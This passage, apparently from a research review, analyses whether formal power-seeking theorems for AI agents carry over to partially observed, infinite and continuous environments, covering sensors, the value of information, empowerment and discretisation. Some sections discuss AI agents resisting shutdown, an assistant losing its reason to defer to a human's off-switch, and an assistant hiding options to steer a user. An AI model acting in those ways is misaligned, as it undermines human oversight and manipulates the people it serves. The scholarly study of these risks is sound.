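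If only the long run matters, the start and the two rooms can be ignored, and each plan reduces to a lottery with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Theorem A.13 then applies with two copies, because the right-hand lottery can be swapped with either left-hand lottery while the other stays fixed. Left is therefore at least as good as right for at least two thirds of every orbit. Under uniform IID reward, left is optimal with probability exactly 2/3, and POWER is about 0.63 in s₁ and 0.50 in s₂. The two-copy version fails at γ = 0.9, because swapping s₁ with s₂ also changes the plan that should stay fixed.

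The result depends on what the agent's goals are about, as it did for the webcam.

| What goals can depend on | Distinct options after left | Distinct options after right | Share that favour left over right, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden final state | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Actions and observations | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Observations only | 1 | 1 (the same one) | None, since every plan ties |

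A blind agent has only one possible observation history, so every policy does equally well on a goal about observations. If the goal also covers the agent's actions, the two ways of acting in s₂ count as different outcomes even though they have identical effects, and the tendency disappears. Only the first row defines the goal by what happens in the world.

This agent loses nothing by not seeing the outcome of the chance event, because it makes its last choice before the event happens. If it could see the outcome, it would know which terminal state it had reached but could do nothing about it. Observation matters when a chance event comes before one of the agent's choices.

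### Changing the sensor

Suppose that going left leads to a dead end, while going right leads to a landing with two doors. A coin toss that the agent cannot see decides which door leads to a kitchen and which to a garden. On the landing, the agent gets one reading from a sensor that identifies the kitchen door correctly with probability q. The agent stays for good in whichever place it enters, and it cares only about the long run.

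With a perfect sensor, the agent can reach the kitchen or the garden for certain. Each is a copy of the dead end, so going right is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, as in the four-state graph. With q = 0.9, an agent that wants the kitchen reaches it with probability 0.9 and the garden with probability 0.1, and the reverse holds for one that wants the garden. The agent can also ignore the sensor, which gives a 50/50 lottery. None of these lotteries is a copy of the dead end, which is a sure outcome.

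The table shows how often going right is optimal under uniform IID reward and across the six ways of assigning the rewards 1, 0.95 and 0 to the dead end, the kitchen and the garden.

| Accuracy of the sensor | Share under uniform IID reward | Assignments of 1, 0.95 and 0 that favour right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 4 of 6 |
| 0.99 | 66.3% | 4 of 6 |
| 0.9 | 63.3% | 2 of 6 |
| 0.5 (no information) | 50% | 2 of 6 |

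When the dead end is worth 0.95 and the sensor is 90% accurate, an agent that goes right can expect at most 0.9, so it does better to take the certain 0.95, even though something worth 1 lies behind one of the doors. The share under uniform reward changes smoothly, as it did with the pit, but the claim about every orbit fails for any imperfect sensor. If the sensor is 99% accurate, for example, a dead end worth 0.995 reverses the result in the same way.

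The doors and rooms never changed in this example, so a modeller who drew only the transitions would wrongly conclude that the symmetry holds when q is below 1. Similarly, two otherwise identical rooms are not copies of each other if one is foggy. The bound for approximate copies still applies, with η = 1 − q here. At q = 0.9, it covers only reward functions that favour the dead end by more than 0.2, and neither of the dead-end rewards that reverse the result gives a margin that large.

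However, the swap argument still works despite some mismatches. Suppose both sides of the start have a landing of this kind, each with its own pair of rooms, and the left sensor is 81% accurate and the right one 80%. No swap turns a lottery with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20 into one with 0.81 and 0.19, so the left side has no exact copy of the right side's lottery. But an agent on the left could imitate the worse sensor by following its reading about 98.4% of the time and doing the opposite otherwise, which would take it to the room it wants with probability 0.80. An optimal agent never needs to do this, because its best unrandomised plan is at least as good as any mixture of plans. Left is therefore at least as good for most reward functions. The sets of lotteries in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* already include those from random strategies, so that framework counts the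 left side as a match.

### Without a time limit

An agent that can act forever has infinitely many plans, because each plan can depend on an ever longer history. The swap argument can still hold when γ is below 1, because steps after the T-th carry only a fraction γᵀ of the total discounted weight. At γ = 0.9, that is less than 1% after 44 steps. If one swap φ provides the required copies at every time limit, the argument holds up to an error that shrinks to zero as the limit grows, so it also holds without a limit. The proof is short, but checking the copies at every time limit may take longer.

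At γ = 1, there may be no best plan. Suppose the agent on the landing can consult the 90% sensor as often as it likes before choosing a door, with independent errors each time. If it follows the majority of three readings, it is right with probability 0.972, and more readings bring it closer to certainty. Delay does not reduce its long-run reward, so if the kitchen is worth 1 and the garden 0, the agent can improve on any plan that stops after a fixed number of readings by taking more. But an agent that never stops reading never opens a door.

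The 2021 definition of the probability that an action is optimal relies on the fact that every reward function in a finite MDP has an optimal policy. In the POMDP with unlimited readings, no policy that goes right is optimal under these rewards, even when the dead end is worth only 0.5 and going right is the better choice. A theorem for this case would have to compare the values that policies can approach. By that comparison, going right is again better in 4 of the 6 assignments of 1, 0.95 and 0, because the agent can come as close as it likes to a sure outcome. This restores, in the limit, the symmetry that the sensor's errors broke when there was a time limit.

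Turner and Tadepalli's general result on retargetable decision procedures does not assume a finite environment, but they write that they "do not see how to apply that result" to POMDPs with infinitely many states. The examples above are different because they have infinitely many beliefs but finitely many hidden states, so the visit vectors have finitely many entries and rewards have finite orbits. Neither property holds when there are infinitely many hidden states.

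### The state of proof

Turner and colleagues left partial observation to future work in 2021, and nobody appears to have published a theorem about most reward functions in POMDPs since then. The finite-horizon result follows from Theorem A.13 when the outcomes are hidden states, but the check on a nine-state environment does not show which POMDPs have matching options.

The follow-up theorems extend the 2021 results in directions other than partial observability. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study how training affects the incentives, but still use finite MDPs. Tarsney's decision trees come closer to covering partial observability. A POMDP with a time limit and a goal about its final hidden state can be turned into such a tree, with a chance node for each observation and a final one that determines which hidden state the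 agent was in. His results then apply, including his finding that many pairs of options have no ranking. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint about how human overrides affect an agent's plans, lists three settings in which power-seeking has been proved or measured: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under assumptions about training, and small reinforcement-learning environments. It does not list partially observed environments separately.

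The nearest formal result about shutdown in POMDPs is an impossibility result that does not count goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) considers finite POMDPs with γ strictly between 0 and 1 and three added features. A shutdown action leads to a state with reward 0 forever. A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. Some states that humans regard as catastrophic have positive reward. The paper concludes that an agent maximising a single reward signal cannot meet five standard requirements across this whole class of environments, whatever the signal. The requirements include shutting down when asked and not preventing humans from pressing the button.

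The conflict arises because an agent in a catastrophic state that gives a reward of 0.1 per step can stay there and collect a positive total, or shut down and collect nothing. The proposition assumes that the shutdown state has a lower value than the alternative, so the proof needs no symmetry and does not have to permute rewards over infinitely many beliefs. Nayebi says that the result also extends to non-Markov environments. But the assumptions exclude a version of the same POMDP in which shutdown gives a reward of 1 per step and everything else gives less, and the proposition does not establish how many reward functions satisfy them. It shows that badly chosen rewards can produce resistance to shutdown under partial observation, but not that most rewards do, as a power-seeking theorem would.

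Nayebi also describes a finding by Garber and colleagues (2025) about a game in which an AI assistant can act, switch itself off or wait for a human who may switch it off, and neither of them sees the whole state. Giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant less inclined to wait. The assistant's decision to wait also conveys information to the human, which makes the effect of a better sensor harder to predict. Unlike the POMDPs above, this game has two decision-makers, and the finding suggests that the assumptions of full observation and a single agent will be difficult to relax separately.

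## Gathering information as a way of gaining power

In a known and fully observed environment, an agent can gain POWER only by moving to a better state, because it has nothing left to learn. An agent that observes only part of its environment can also gain POWER by learning something that makes its existing options worth more.

### A hidden coin

An agent has two buttons. One leads to outcome x and the other to outcome y, and both outcomes are permanent. A coin flip has already determined which button leads to which outcome, but the agent cannot see the result. The agent's reward depends only on the outcome, and the rewards for x and y are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution.

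If an agent doesn't know how the coin landed, either button is a 50/50 lottery worth the average of the two rewards, so its POWER is 1/2, the same as if there were only one outcome. An agent that knows how the coin landed presses the button for the better outcome, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two uniform draws, 2/3. The buttons and outcomes are the same in both cases. A modeller who made the coin part of a fully observed state would calculate a POWER of 2/3 in both cases, and so would overstate the power of an agent that cannot see the coin.

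Partial knowledge gives a POWER between 1/2 and 2/3. If the agent is right about the coin with probability p ≥ 1/2, it gets the better outcome with probability p and the worse one otherwise, so its POWER is 2p/3 + (1 − p)/3 = (1 + p)/3. A sensor that is right 85% of the time gives a POWER of 0.617.

### Why free information never hurts

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before deciding. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

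"Free" here means that looking costs nothing, leaves every option available and does not change what the options lead to. Let z be a possible result of looking, P(z) its probability, and EU(a | z) the expected utility of option a given that result. Then

$$\max_a \sum_z P(z)\,EU(a\mid z)\ \le\ \sum_z P(z)\,\max_a EU(a\mid z).$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, because averaging an option's expected utility over the possible results gives its expected utility today. The right side is the value of seeing the result first and then choosing the best option. An agent that has seen the result can still pick the option it would have picked without seeing it, so each term on the right is at least as large as the corresponding term on the left.

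The two sides are equal if no result would change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent with the 85% sensor takes a second, independent reading. As in the tiger problem, this either raises its confidence to 97% or returns it to 50%. In both cases it may as well press the same button, so average POWER stays at 0.617. A third reading can change its choice, because the second and third may both contradict the first. The majority of three readings is right 94% of the time, which raises average POWER to 0.646. If the first two readings disagree, the agent's POWER does fall to 0.5, but the theorem covers only the average over results.

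This argument holds for every reward function, whereas the power-seeking theorems cover only most reward functions in each orbit and require one set of options to contain a copy of another. Averaging over reward functions preserves the inequality, so free information never lowers expected POWER under any distribution over goals. In the terms of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looking gives an agent power in the first sense, because it adds lotteries and removes none. But the argument only compares an agent with a less informed version of itself, and does not show that the agent would avoid shutdown.

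It also requires that goals not depend on whether the agent looked. If they can depend on this, the coin example has four outcomes (x or y, seen or unseen), and looking is optimal for only 17/24 (71%) of uniform IID reward functions. Looking is still at least as good for most reward functions, because swapping the rewards of each seen outcome and its unseen counterpart turns any reward function for which not looking is better into one for which looking is better.

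### Comparing two sources of information

The mathematician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another for every decision-maker. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) starts from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, which says that one experiment is more informative than a second if a decision-maker can achieve with the first any result achievable with the second. Under Blackwell's alternative test, the first is more informative if randomly degrading its readings can reproduce the second's. In the earlier example of two landings, the 81% sensor passes this test against the 80% one. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gives a new proof that the definition and the test agree, and removes an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

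Many pairs of sensors fail the test in both directions. Suppose the agent also has a third button that leads to z for certain. Sensor A reports the coin correctly 80% of the time. Sensor B always reports heads correctly but reports tails correctly only half the time. If one hidden outcome is worth 1 and the other outcome and z are worth 0, the agent averages 0.8 with A and 0.75 with B. If z is worth 0.9 instead, A doesn't help, because an 80% chance of 1 is worse than z, so the agent gets 0.9. With B, it averages 0.925, because it can take z when the sensor reports heads and get the outcome worth 1 for certain when the sensor reports tails. Which sensor is better depends on the goal, so ranking them by POWER again requires a distribution over goals.

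Other papers examine the theorem's remaining conditions. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends it to agents that update on uncertain evidence. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision rules, it fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as those that assign the coin a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and then examines what the proof assumes.

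### Paying for information with time

Looking usually takes time. Suppose it delays the outcome by one step, and the agent gets no reward until it reaches an outcome. Let M be the larger of the two rewards and m the smaller. An agent that presses a button at once expects (M + m)/2 per step. An agent that looks gets M per step but starts one step later, which multiplies the total by γ. Looking is therefore better when

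$$\gamma M>\frac{M+m}{2},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{m}{M}<2\gamma-1.$$

Given the larger of two uniform draws, M, the smaller draw, m, is uniform between 0 and M, so the ratio m/M is uniform between 0 and 1. Looking is therefore optimal with probability 2γ − 1 if γ is above 1/2, and with probability zero otherwise.

At γ = 0.9, the 20% of goals that favour acting at once are those for which the two outcomes are almost equally good. If the outcomes are worth 1 and 0.9, for example, acting now gives 0.95 and looking gives 0.9. Swapping the two rewards doesn't change either value, so no partner goal favours looking.

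That result assumes that waiting gives no reward. If the state where the agent waits has its own reward, drawn the same way as the others, that reward is sometimes high, and looking is optimal with probability (1 + 2γ)/3 for γ ≥ 1/2.

| γ | Looking is optimal, if waiting pays nothing | Looking is optimal, if waiting has its own random reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 93% |
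| 0.99 | 98% | 99% |

When γ is at least 1/2, a claim about most reward functions also holds in the second model. Three rewards can be assigned to x, y and the waiting place in six ways, and acting at once can be better than looking only in the two where the waiting place gets the lowest reward. Looking is therefore optimal for at least two thirds of the assignments.

In both models, looking seeks POWER at every discount rate γ, because it leads to a position with POWER 2/3, while pressing a button leads to a terminal state with POWER 1/2. But when γ is at most 1/2 and waiting earns no reward, looking is never the better action.

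Accuracy matters too. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for waiting, a sensor that is right 70% of the time is worth the delay for 57% of reward functions, while one that is right less than about 56% of the time is not worth it for any.

### When looking closes off options

A crash test shows how a car fails but destroys the car. When gathering information removes options in this way, Good's argument no longer applies, because the agent may no longer be able to do what it would have done without the information.

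To add this to the coin example, suppose that the agent also has n buttons, each certain to lead to a different outcome, and that it must give them all up to see the coin. Let γ = 1, so that delay doesn't matter. Looking is better if x or y has the highest reward of all n + 2 outcomes. Otherwise, the best outcome is one the agent would give up by looking.

| Sure outcomes given up | POWER without looking | POWER after looking | Share of reward functions that favour looking |
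|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | All |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 2/5 |

Whether most reward functions favour gathering information depends on how many options the agent gains and loses by doing so, as it did in the four-state graph. With three or more sure outcomes at stake, most reward functions favour not gathering it, so no general theorem could show the opposite here.

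### Other people who notice

Good's argument also assumes that other people don't react when the agent gathers information. Suppose a coin has been tossed to decide which of two people gets a prize of 100, and neither has seen the result. Each values an amount of money at its square root, so both prefer a certain 50 (worth 7.07) to an even chance of 100 (worth 5 on average). If neither looks, they will agree to split the prize. If one is known to have looked, the other will refuse to split it, because someone who has looked would offer to do so only after losing. Both are then left with 5 on average. If one looks in secret, that person can split the prize after losing and keep all of it after winning, for an average of 8.54. The same information can therefore help or hurt the person who has it, depending on whether the other person knows they looked.

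Economists have long known that common knowledge can leave every player in a competitive game worse off. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites this result and studies what happens when the players want the same thing. In its games, a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, and each sees only part of the world. The assistant interferes with observations if it chooses one action over another that would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative observation in Blackwell's sense.

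In one example from Emmons and colleagues, a human asks a computer which versions of CUDA, a software package for programming graphics chips, she can install. Only some of them work with her other software, and only her AI assistant knows which. The assistant can hide versions from the list but cannot send her a message. If four versions are available and one works, a human who sees the full list has a one in four chance of picking it. If the assistant hides the other three, she picks the right one. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to interfere, even though the human also plays optimally.

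This is consistent with the value of information because the choice of which entries to hide conveys what the assistant knows. A human who knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions. Even single acts of interference are unnecessary if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the human unlimited free messages. Emmons and colleagues doubt that the second condition holds in practice, since messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

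They found two further reasons to interfere, both of which arise when the human does not play optimally. If she always picks the option she likes best at that moment, the assistant may have to disguise her options to find out what she prefers. The assistant may also interfere to reduce her errors. Suppose one of two command flags is worthless and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which flag is better. An optimal reader gets 4 on average from either. A Boltzmann-rational reader, who makes more mistakes when the stakes are small, averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

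In all of these results, the assistant wants exactly what the human wants. An assistant with other goals could hide the same entries to steer her toward a version that suits it. The finding about waiting that Nayebi describes comes from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), in which an assistant that sees everything never needs to defer to the human. An assistant that gathers enough information can therefore lose its reason to wait for her decision.

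### Empowerment

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses information theory to define another measure of power, one that doesn't depend on an agent's goals. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions could transmit to its later sensor readings. In a deterministic world, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states the agent can reach.

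An agent that cannot see the coin has 0 bits of empowerment, because both buttons give the same 50/50 lottery, while an agent that can see it has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues also report a counterpart to Good's theorem, that knowing more about the state of the world never lowers average empowerment.

However, information affects the two measures differently. One reading from the 85% sensor gives 0.39 bits. A second raises the average to 0.60 bits, but it doesn't help the agent choose a button, so average POWER stays the same. Empowerment also counts only effects the agent can sense. The blind agent in the nine-state environment therefore has zero empowerment everywhere, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death, but its POWER is 0.63 in one room and 0.50 in the other.

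In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, it takes one value for odd numbers of steps and another for even numbers, so it has no long-run limit, whereas POWER does. They also argue that empowerment doesn't capture how present choices affect later ones. Suppose an agent moves to A or B on its first step, then to C or D on its second, and stays there. In one version it can reach both C and D from either A or B, and in the other A always leads to C and B to D. In both versions the agent can reach two states after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon. With γ = 0.5 and uniform IID reward, its POWER is 0.67 in the first version and 0.62 in the second.

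Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could handle such cases by measuring influence over whole trajectories. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a measure of this kind and finds a different problem. In its example, a robot chooses which of two interfaces a person with four possible goals can use. One has seven switches that affect none of the goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the person reach any of the goals, but has only 13 distinguishable trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would choose the switches and leave every goal unattainable.

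Using POWER avoids this mistake only if the goals in the distribution don't depend on the switches. Under IID reward over all states and γ = 1, the 128 switch patterns give a POWER of 128/129, while the five lasting states of the useful interface give only 5/6.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random one-step environments of 50 states each, where every outcome was one of the person's goals, so no outcome was irrelevant. In these environments, their attainment score ranks states as POWER would if each goal were to reach one particular outcome. The score's average rank correlation with empowerment was 0.58, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the states in the same order.

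## Infinite and continuous state spaces

Every environment so far had finitely many outcomes over which goals were defined, even when the agent could hold infinitely many beliefs. Many real environments have infinitely many outcomes. A robot arm can stop at any angle, and a program can keep counting for as long as it runs.

The theorems depend on the state space being finite. Their definition of "most" counts the members of an orbit, POWER averages the value of a best option, and some of the proofs discard options that are not best for any goal. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no meaningful count and no best option, and it may be unclear which options the proofs can discard.

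Nobody appears to have published a power-seeking theorem for continuous or countably infinite MDPs. Thorstad's list of existing theorems includes only one that does not build on the 2021 framework, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, even that theorem divides the environment into discrete regions, among which the agent allocates its resources.

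### Counting an infinite orbit

Suppose an endless corridor has a room at every step, and an agent can choose a room to stay in forever. Every tenth room is red and the rest are blue. Before entering the corridor, the agent must take either a red key or a blue key, and each key opens only rooms of its own colour. The agent cares only about the long run, so the distance to a room doesn't matter.

The goals that give reward 1 to one room and 0 to all the others form a single orbit, with one member per room. If we count along the corridor, nine out of ten members favour the blue key. But there are infinitely many rooms of each colour, so we can also list them in the order red, blue, red, blue, and so on. If we count along that list, half the members favour each key. Both lists include every room exactly once, so the orbit alone does not determine which fraction is right.

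Continuous outcomes make this worse. Suppose an agent can end up anywhere on a 1 cm track or a 1 m track. Swapping the point x centimetres along the short track with the point x metres along the long one turns each track into the other, so each contains a copy of the other. Each also contains a million copies of the other, because it can be cut into a million pieces and each piece rescaled to the other track's length. If Theorem A.13 applied, the agent would choose the short track at least a million times as often as the long one, and the long one at least a million times as often as the short one. In a finite orbit, both claims could hold only if neither track was ever chosen over the other. In an infinite orbit they hold trivially, because a million times infinity is no larger than infinity.

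Comparing the tracks using a measure of size that no permutation changes does not help. Suppose the short track has size m. Each half is a copy of the whole, so each half also has size m. Then m = 2m, so m must be zero or infinite.

This problem also applies to shutdown, even when shutdown is a single state and there are infinitely many others. If a reward function gives every state a different reward, infinitely many members of its orbit give shutdown the highest reward, because there are infinitely many ways to assign the remaining rewards to the other states.

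"Most" means giving every member of an orbit equal weight. This is at least a natural default for a finite orbit, but an infinite orbit may have no default, so the modeller has to specify how much weight each set of goals receives.

### When every state has maximal POWER

IID reward supplies the missing weights for a countable set of outcomes, but POWER can then fail to distinguish between two infinite sets of options. With n lasting options and uniform rewards between 0 and 1, POWER at γ = 1 is n/(n + 1). This is about 0.999 for a thousand options and 1, the highest possible value, for infinitely many. In the endless corridor, the red key and the blue key both lead to a POWER of 1, although the red key opens only a tenth of the rooms.

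Shutdown still differs from survival. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and survival is better with probability 1 because some room is almost certain to be better than the dead end. So under IID reward, an infinite environment strengthens the result about shutdown but removes the distinction between having many options and having far more.

Other symmetric distributions have the same effect. Tarsney requires all permutations of a utility function to be equally likely, and assumes finitely many outcomes. For an infinite list of outcomes, a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti implies that any distribution with this symmetry is equivalent to picking a probability distribution at random, then drawing each outcome's utility independently from it. Any infinite set of outcomes then almost certainly contains utilities arbitrarily close to the same upper limit, so the two keys tie.

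There may also be no best room. Under uniform IID reward, almost surely no room has a reward of exactly 1, but some rooms come arbitrarily close, so for every room there is a better one further along. If the corridor itself gives no reward, an agent that cares only about the long run can always improve its plan by walking further, but it gets nothing if it never stops. Nearly every reward function therefore lacks an optimal policy, as some did when the agent could consult its sensor without limit. A satisficer that accepts the first room with a reward of at least 0.99 still settles, after trying 100 rooms on average.

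Discounting solves both problems in this example, because a room's reward cannot make up for a long enough wait to reach it. The table compares a corridor with a room at every step to one with a room at every second step. Room rewards are IID uniform, and walking gives no reward.

| γ | POWER with a room at every step | POWER with a room at every second step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
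| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fix works in the corridor because reaching more rooms takes more time. It fails if the agent can reach infinitely many outcomes in one step, as a robot can when it chooses an angle for its arm from a continuous range.

IID reward is poorly behaved when outcomes form a continuum. A real robot's movements have small errors, so the value of a movement is an average of the rewards over a short stretch of positions. If every position has its own independent reward, the rewards vary so erratically between nearby positions that this average does not exist in the ordinary sense.

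A modeller could try to get around this by dividing the space into ever smaller cells. Suppose a robot can stop in any of ten slots on a track, each 1 mm wide. The modeller divides each slot into equal cells and draws each cell's reward from a uniform distribution. A robot with exact control chooses its cell, while a clumsier one chooses only the slot and ends up in a random cell within it.

| Cells per slot | POWER with exact control | POWER with random error |
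|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.99999 | 0.504 |

As the cells get finer, POWER approaches its maximum if the robot's control is exact. With an error of even less than a millimetre, it instead approaches 1/2, the same as in a dead end, because the average of many independent rewards is nearly always close to 1/2.

### Options that are never best

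Turner and colleagues call an option non-dominated if some reward function makes it strictly better than all the others. In a finite set, at least one of the best options for any reward function is non-dominated, so a proof can ignore the dominated options. Turner wrote in a footnote to a later argument that it is unclear how to define non-dominated options for an infinite set, and that a few key results therefore no longer hold.

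Suppose an agent can prepare for n steps, where n is at least 1, and then reaches outcome x with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ and outcome y otherwise. It cares only about the long run. If it prefers y, one step of preparation is best. If it prefers x, more preparation is always better, so no option is best. The only non-dominated option is therefore one step, which gives an even chance of x or y. A proof that discarded the other options would assign this agent a POWER of 1/2 under uniform IID reward. But an agent that prefers x can make the probability of x as close to 1 as it likes, so the value an agent can approach, averaged over reward functions, is 7/12.

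The definition itself also becomes ambiguous. Suppose a dial sets the probabilities of three outcomes to

$$\tfrac13+0.2\cos\theta,\qquad \tfrac13+0.2\cos(\theta+120^\circ),\qquad \tfrac13+0.2\cos(\theta+240^\circ).$$

For any goal that is not indifferent between the outcomes, exactly one angle θ is best, but nearby angles are almost as good. Every angle is therefore non-dominated if a non-dominated option only has to beat every other option, but none is if it has to beat them all by some fixed margin. The two versions agree for finite sets. The 2021 definition compares an option with the maximum of the rest, which does not exist for the best angle on this dial.

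### One track, divided in different ways

A computer can store only finitely many positions, so one option is to divide a continuous environment into cells and apply the original theorems. The theorems then hold, but their conclusion depends on how the cells are drawn.

Suppose a robot stands at the 2 m mark of a straight track. Its first move commits it permanently to either the near section, from 1 m to 2 m, or the far section, from 2 m to 4 m. It can stop anywhere in the section it enters, and its reward depends only on where it stops. If a modeller divides the track into 1 m cells, there is one near cell and there are two far cells, so under IID reward the far section is better for two thirds of reward functions.

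Another modeller tracks the robot with a camera mounted at the zero mark. A point on the floor d metres away appears below the horizon at a distance proportional to 1/d, so the near section takes up twice as much of the picture as the far one. If the picture has three bands of equal height, two cover the near section and one the far section, so the near section is better for two thirds of reward functions.

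A third modeller enters the tape measurement into a program as a floating-point number, the standard computer format for fractions. This format has as many values between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, so the two sections have equal counts.

| How the model stores the position | Near cells | Far cells | Share of reward functions that favour the far section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape, in metres | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
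| Camera, in bands of equal height | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Floating-point number | 2⁵² | 2⁵² | 1/2 |

Smaller cells do not bring the models closer together. With 1 mm cells, the tape has 1,000 near positions and 2,000 far ones, and the share is still 2/3. But the difference in POWER almost disappears, with values of 0.9990 for the near section and 0.9995 for the far one.

Engineers use all three choices of cells, so none of them is a modelling trick, though splitting one state into many, as in the earlier four-state graph, can look like one. The theorem is correct in each model because each assigns rewards to its own cells. It describes how agents would behave if their goals picked out cells at random, and the cells come from the model rather than the track.

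### The finite-mind defence

Turner argues that a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes and plans, though he presents this as just one consideration. The argument answers some of the objections. If an agent distinguishes only finitely many outcomes and its goal depends only on those distinctions, then a best option exists, every orbit is finite, and counting makes sense. Any agent that runs on a digital computer is finite in this way. But all three models of the track are finite, so the argument gives no reason to prefer any of them. It also changes what causes the tendency. For the agent that uses floating-point numbers, the two sections tie because of the number format, although one is twice as long as the other.

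The defence also applies better to an agent's plans than to their results. A controller with 256 commands has finitely many plans, but if its movements have errors, each plan leads to a probability distribution over a continuum of places, and the swap argument permutes places. A modeller could avoid the continuum by treating each plan as its own outcome, but that would bring back the action log, and the tendency to survive would disappear.

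How well the defence works therefore depends on where an agent's goals come from. If designers train a system on rewards computed from its own inputs, the relevant cells might be those of its encoding. But if they want it to have goals about the outside world, goals that treat neighbouring floating-point numbers as unrelated are a poor model of the goals they would give it.

### Goals built from a few features

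One way to avoid counting states is to count something else that goals depend on. In their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli point out that giving every screen its own reward requires one free parameter per screen, and that people often specify rewards more compactly. They consider a goal with only four parameters, which are the weights that the agent's final score gives to each key, sword, torch and amulet in its inventory.

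Permutations now act on the four weights instead of on screens, so an orbit has at most 24 members. An agent that stays in the first room can end up with a key or with nothing. One that leaves can end up with only a sword, only a torch, only an amulet, or nothing. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three weights turns any goal that favours staying into three goals that favour leaving, so leaving is better at least three times as often as staying. For example, if the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the agent can hold only one item, the key is best in 6 of the 24 arrangements and an item outside the room is best in the other 18. Turner and Tadepalli state the result for all real weights, but the last step of their proof covers only positive ones.

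If the goal could assign a reward to each screen, the ratio would be the number of screens that require leaving the room divided by the number that do not, which is far larger than 3. A realistic goal gives a weaker tendency, but one that does not depend on the number of states. The ratio would still be 3 to 1 if the game recorded the player's position as a continuous quantity and had infinitely many screens. Turner and Tadepalli's general result allows this because it permutes a decision rule's parameters, so it needs finitely many parameters but not a finite environment. Here they apply it to an agent that always finds the best inventory, which not every learning algorithm can do.

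On the track, this approach removes the disagreement between the tape and the camera. Say the near section contains a charger, the far section contains a window and a desk, and a goal gives a different positive weight to being at each of the three. The far section is then better in four of the six arrangements of the weights, regardless of the number of cells.

The modeller still has to choose the features, though, and listing more of them for one section favours that section, just as adding states did. The features must also come in comparable amounts. Suppose the first room held 100 coins instead of one key, and the outside still held one sword, one torch and one amulet. With the weights 1 to 4, the coins would be worth at least 100 and any other item at most 4, so staying would be best in all 24 arrangements, although the list of features is as long as before. Swapping the weights no longer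 produces a partner for each goal, because there are 100 coins but only one of each other item.

### Smooth goals and length-preserving swaps

Most goals about a place would give similar rewards to nearby positions, and a random reward function can do the same. On the track, for example, a modeller can draw a uniform reward for each metre mark and connect the values with straight lines. The best point in a section is then always at a mark. The near section contains the marks at 1 m and 2 m and has a POWER of 2/3. The far section contains the marks at 2 m, 3 m and 4 m and has a POWER of 3/4. The far section is better for half of reward functions and the near section for a quarter. They tie for the remaining quarter, where the shared 2 m mark has the highest reward.

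In this model, every goal has a best option, and averages over small errors exist. Its POWER values are below 1 if the marks are not too close together, though marks 1 mm apart would bring them back to about 0.999. However, the model requires a distance over which goals vary and a way to measure it. If rewards vary smoothly with height in the camera's picture, the marks fall at 1 m, 1.33 m, 2 m and 4 m. The near section then contains three marks and the far section two, with the mark at 2 m in both, so the near section is better for half of reward functions and the far section for a quarter. In this case, at least, there is a reason to prefer measuring with a tape, because warmth, light and the distance to a charger vary with physical position and do not change faster near a camera.

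Smoothness is incompatible with the 2021 definition of "most", since an arbitrary permutation of a smooth function leaves a jumble. The swap argument, however, can use probabilities instead of counts. Let $V_D$ be the least upper bound of what a goal can get from the options in D, which exists for bounded rewards even if no option is best. Suppose a swap φ turns D′ into a part of D and leaves the probability distribution over goals unchanged. Then

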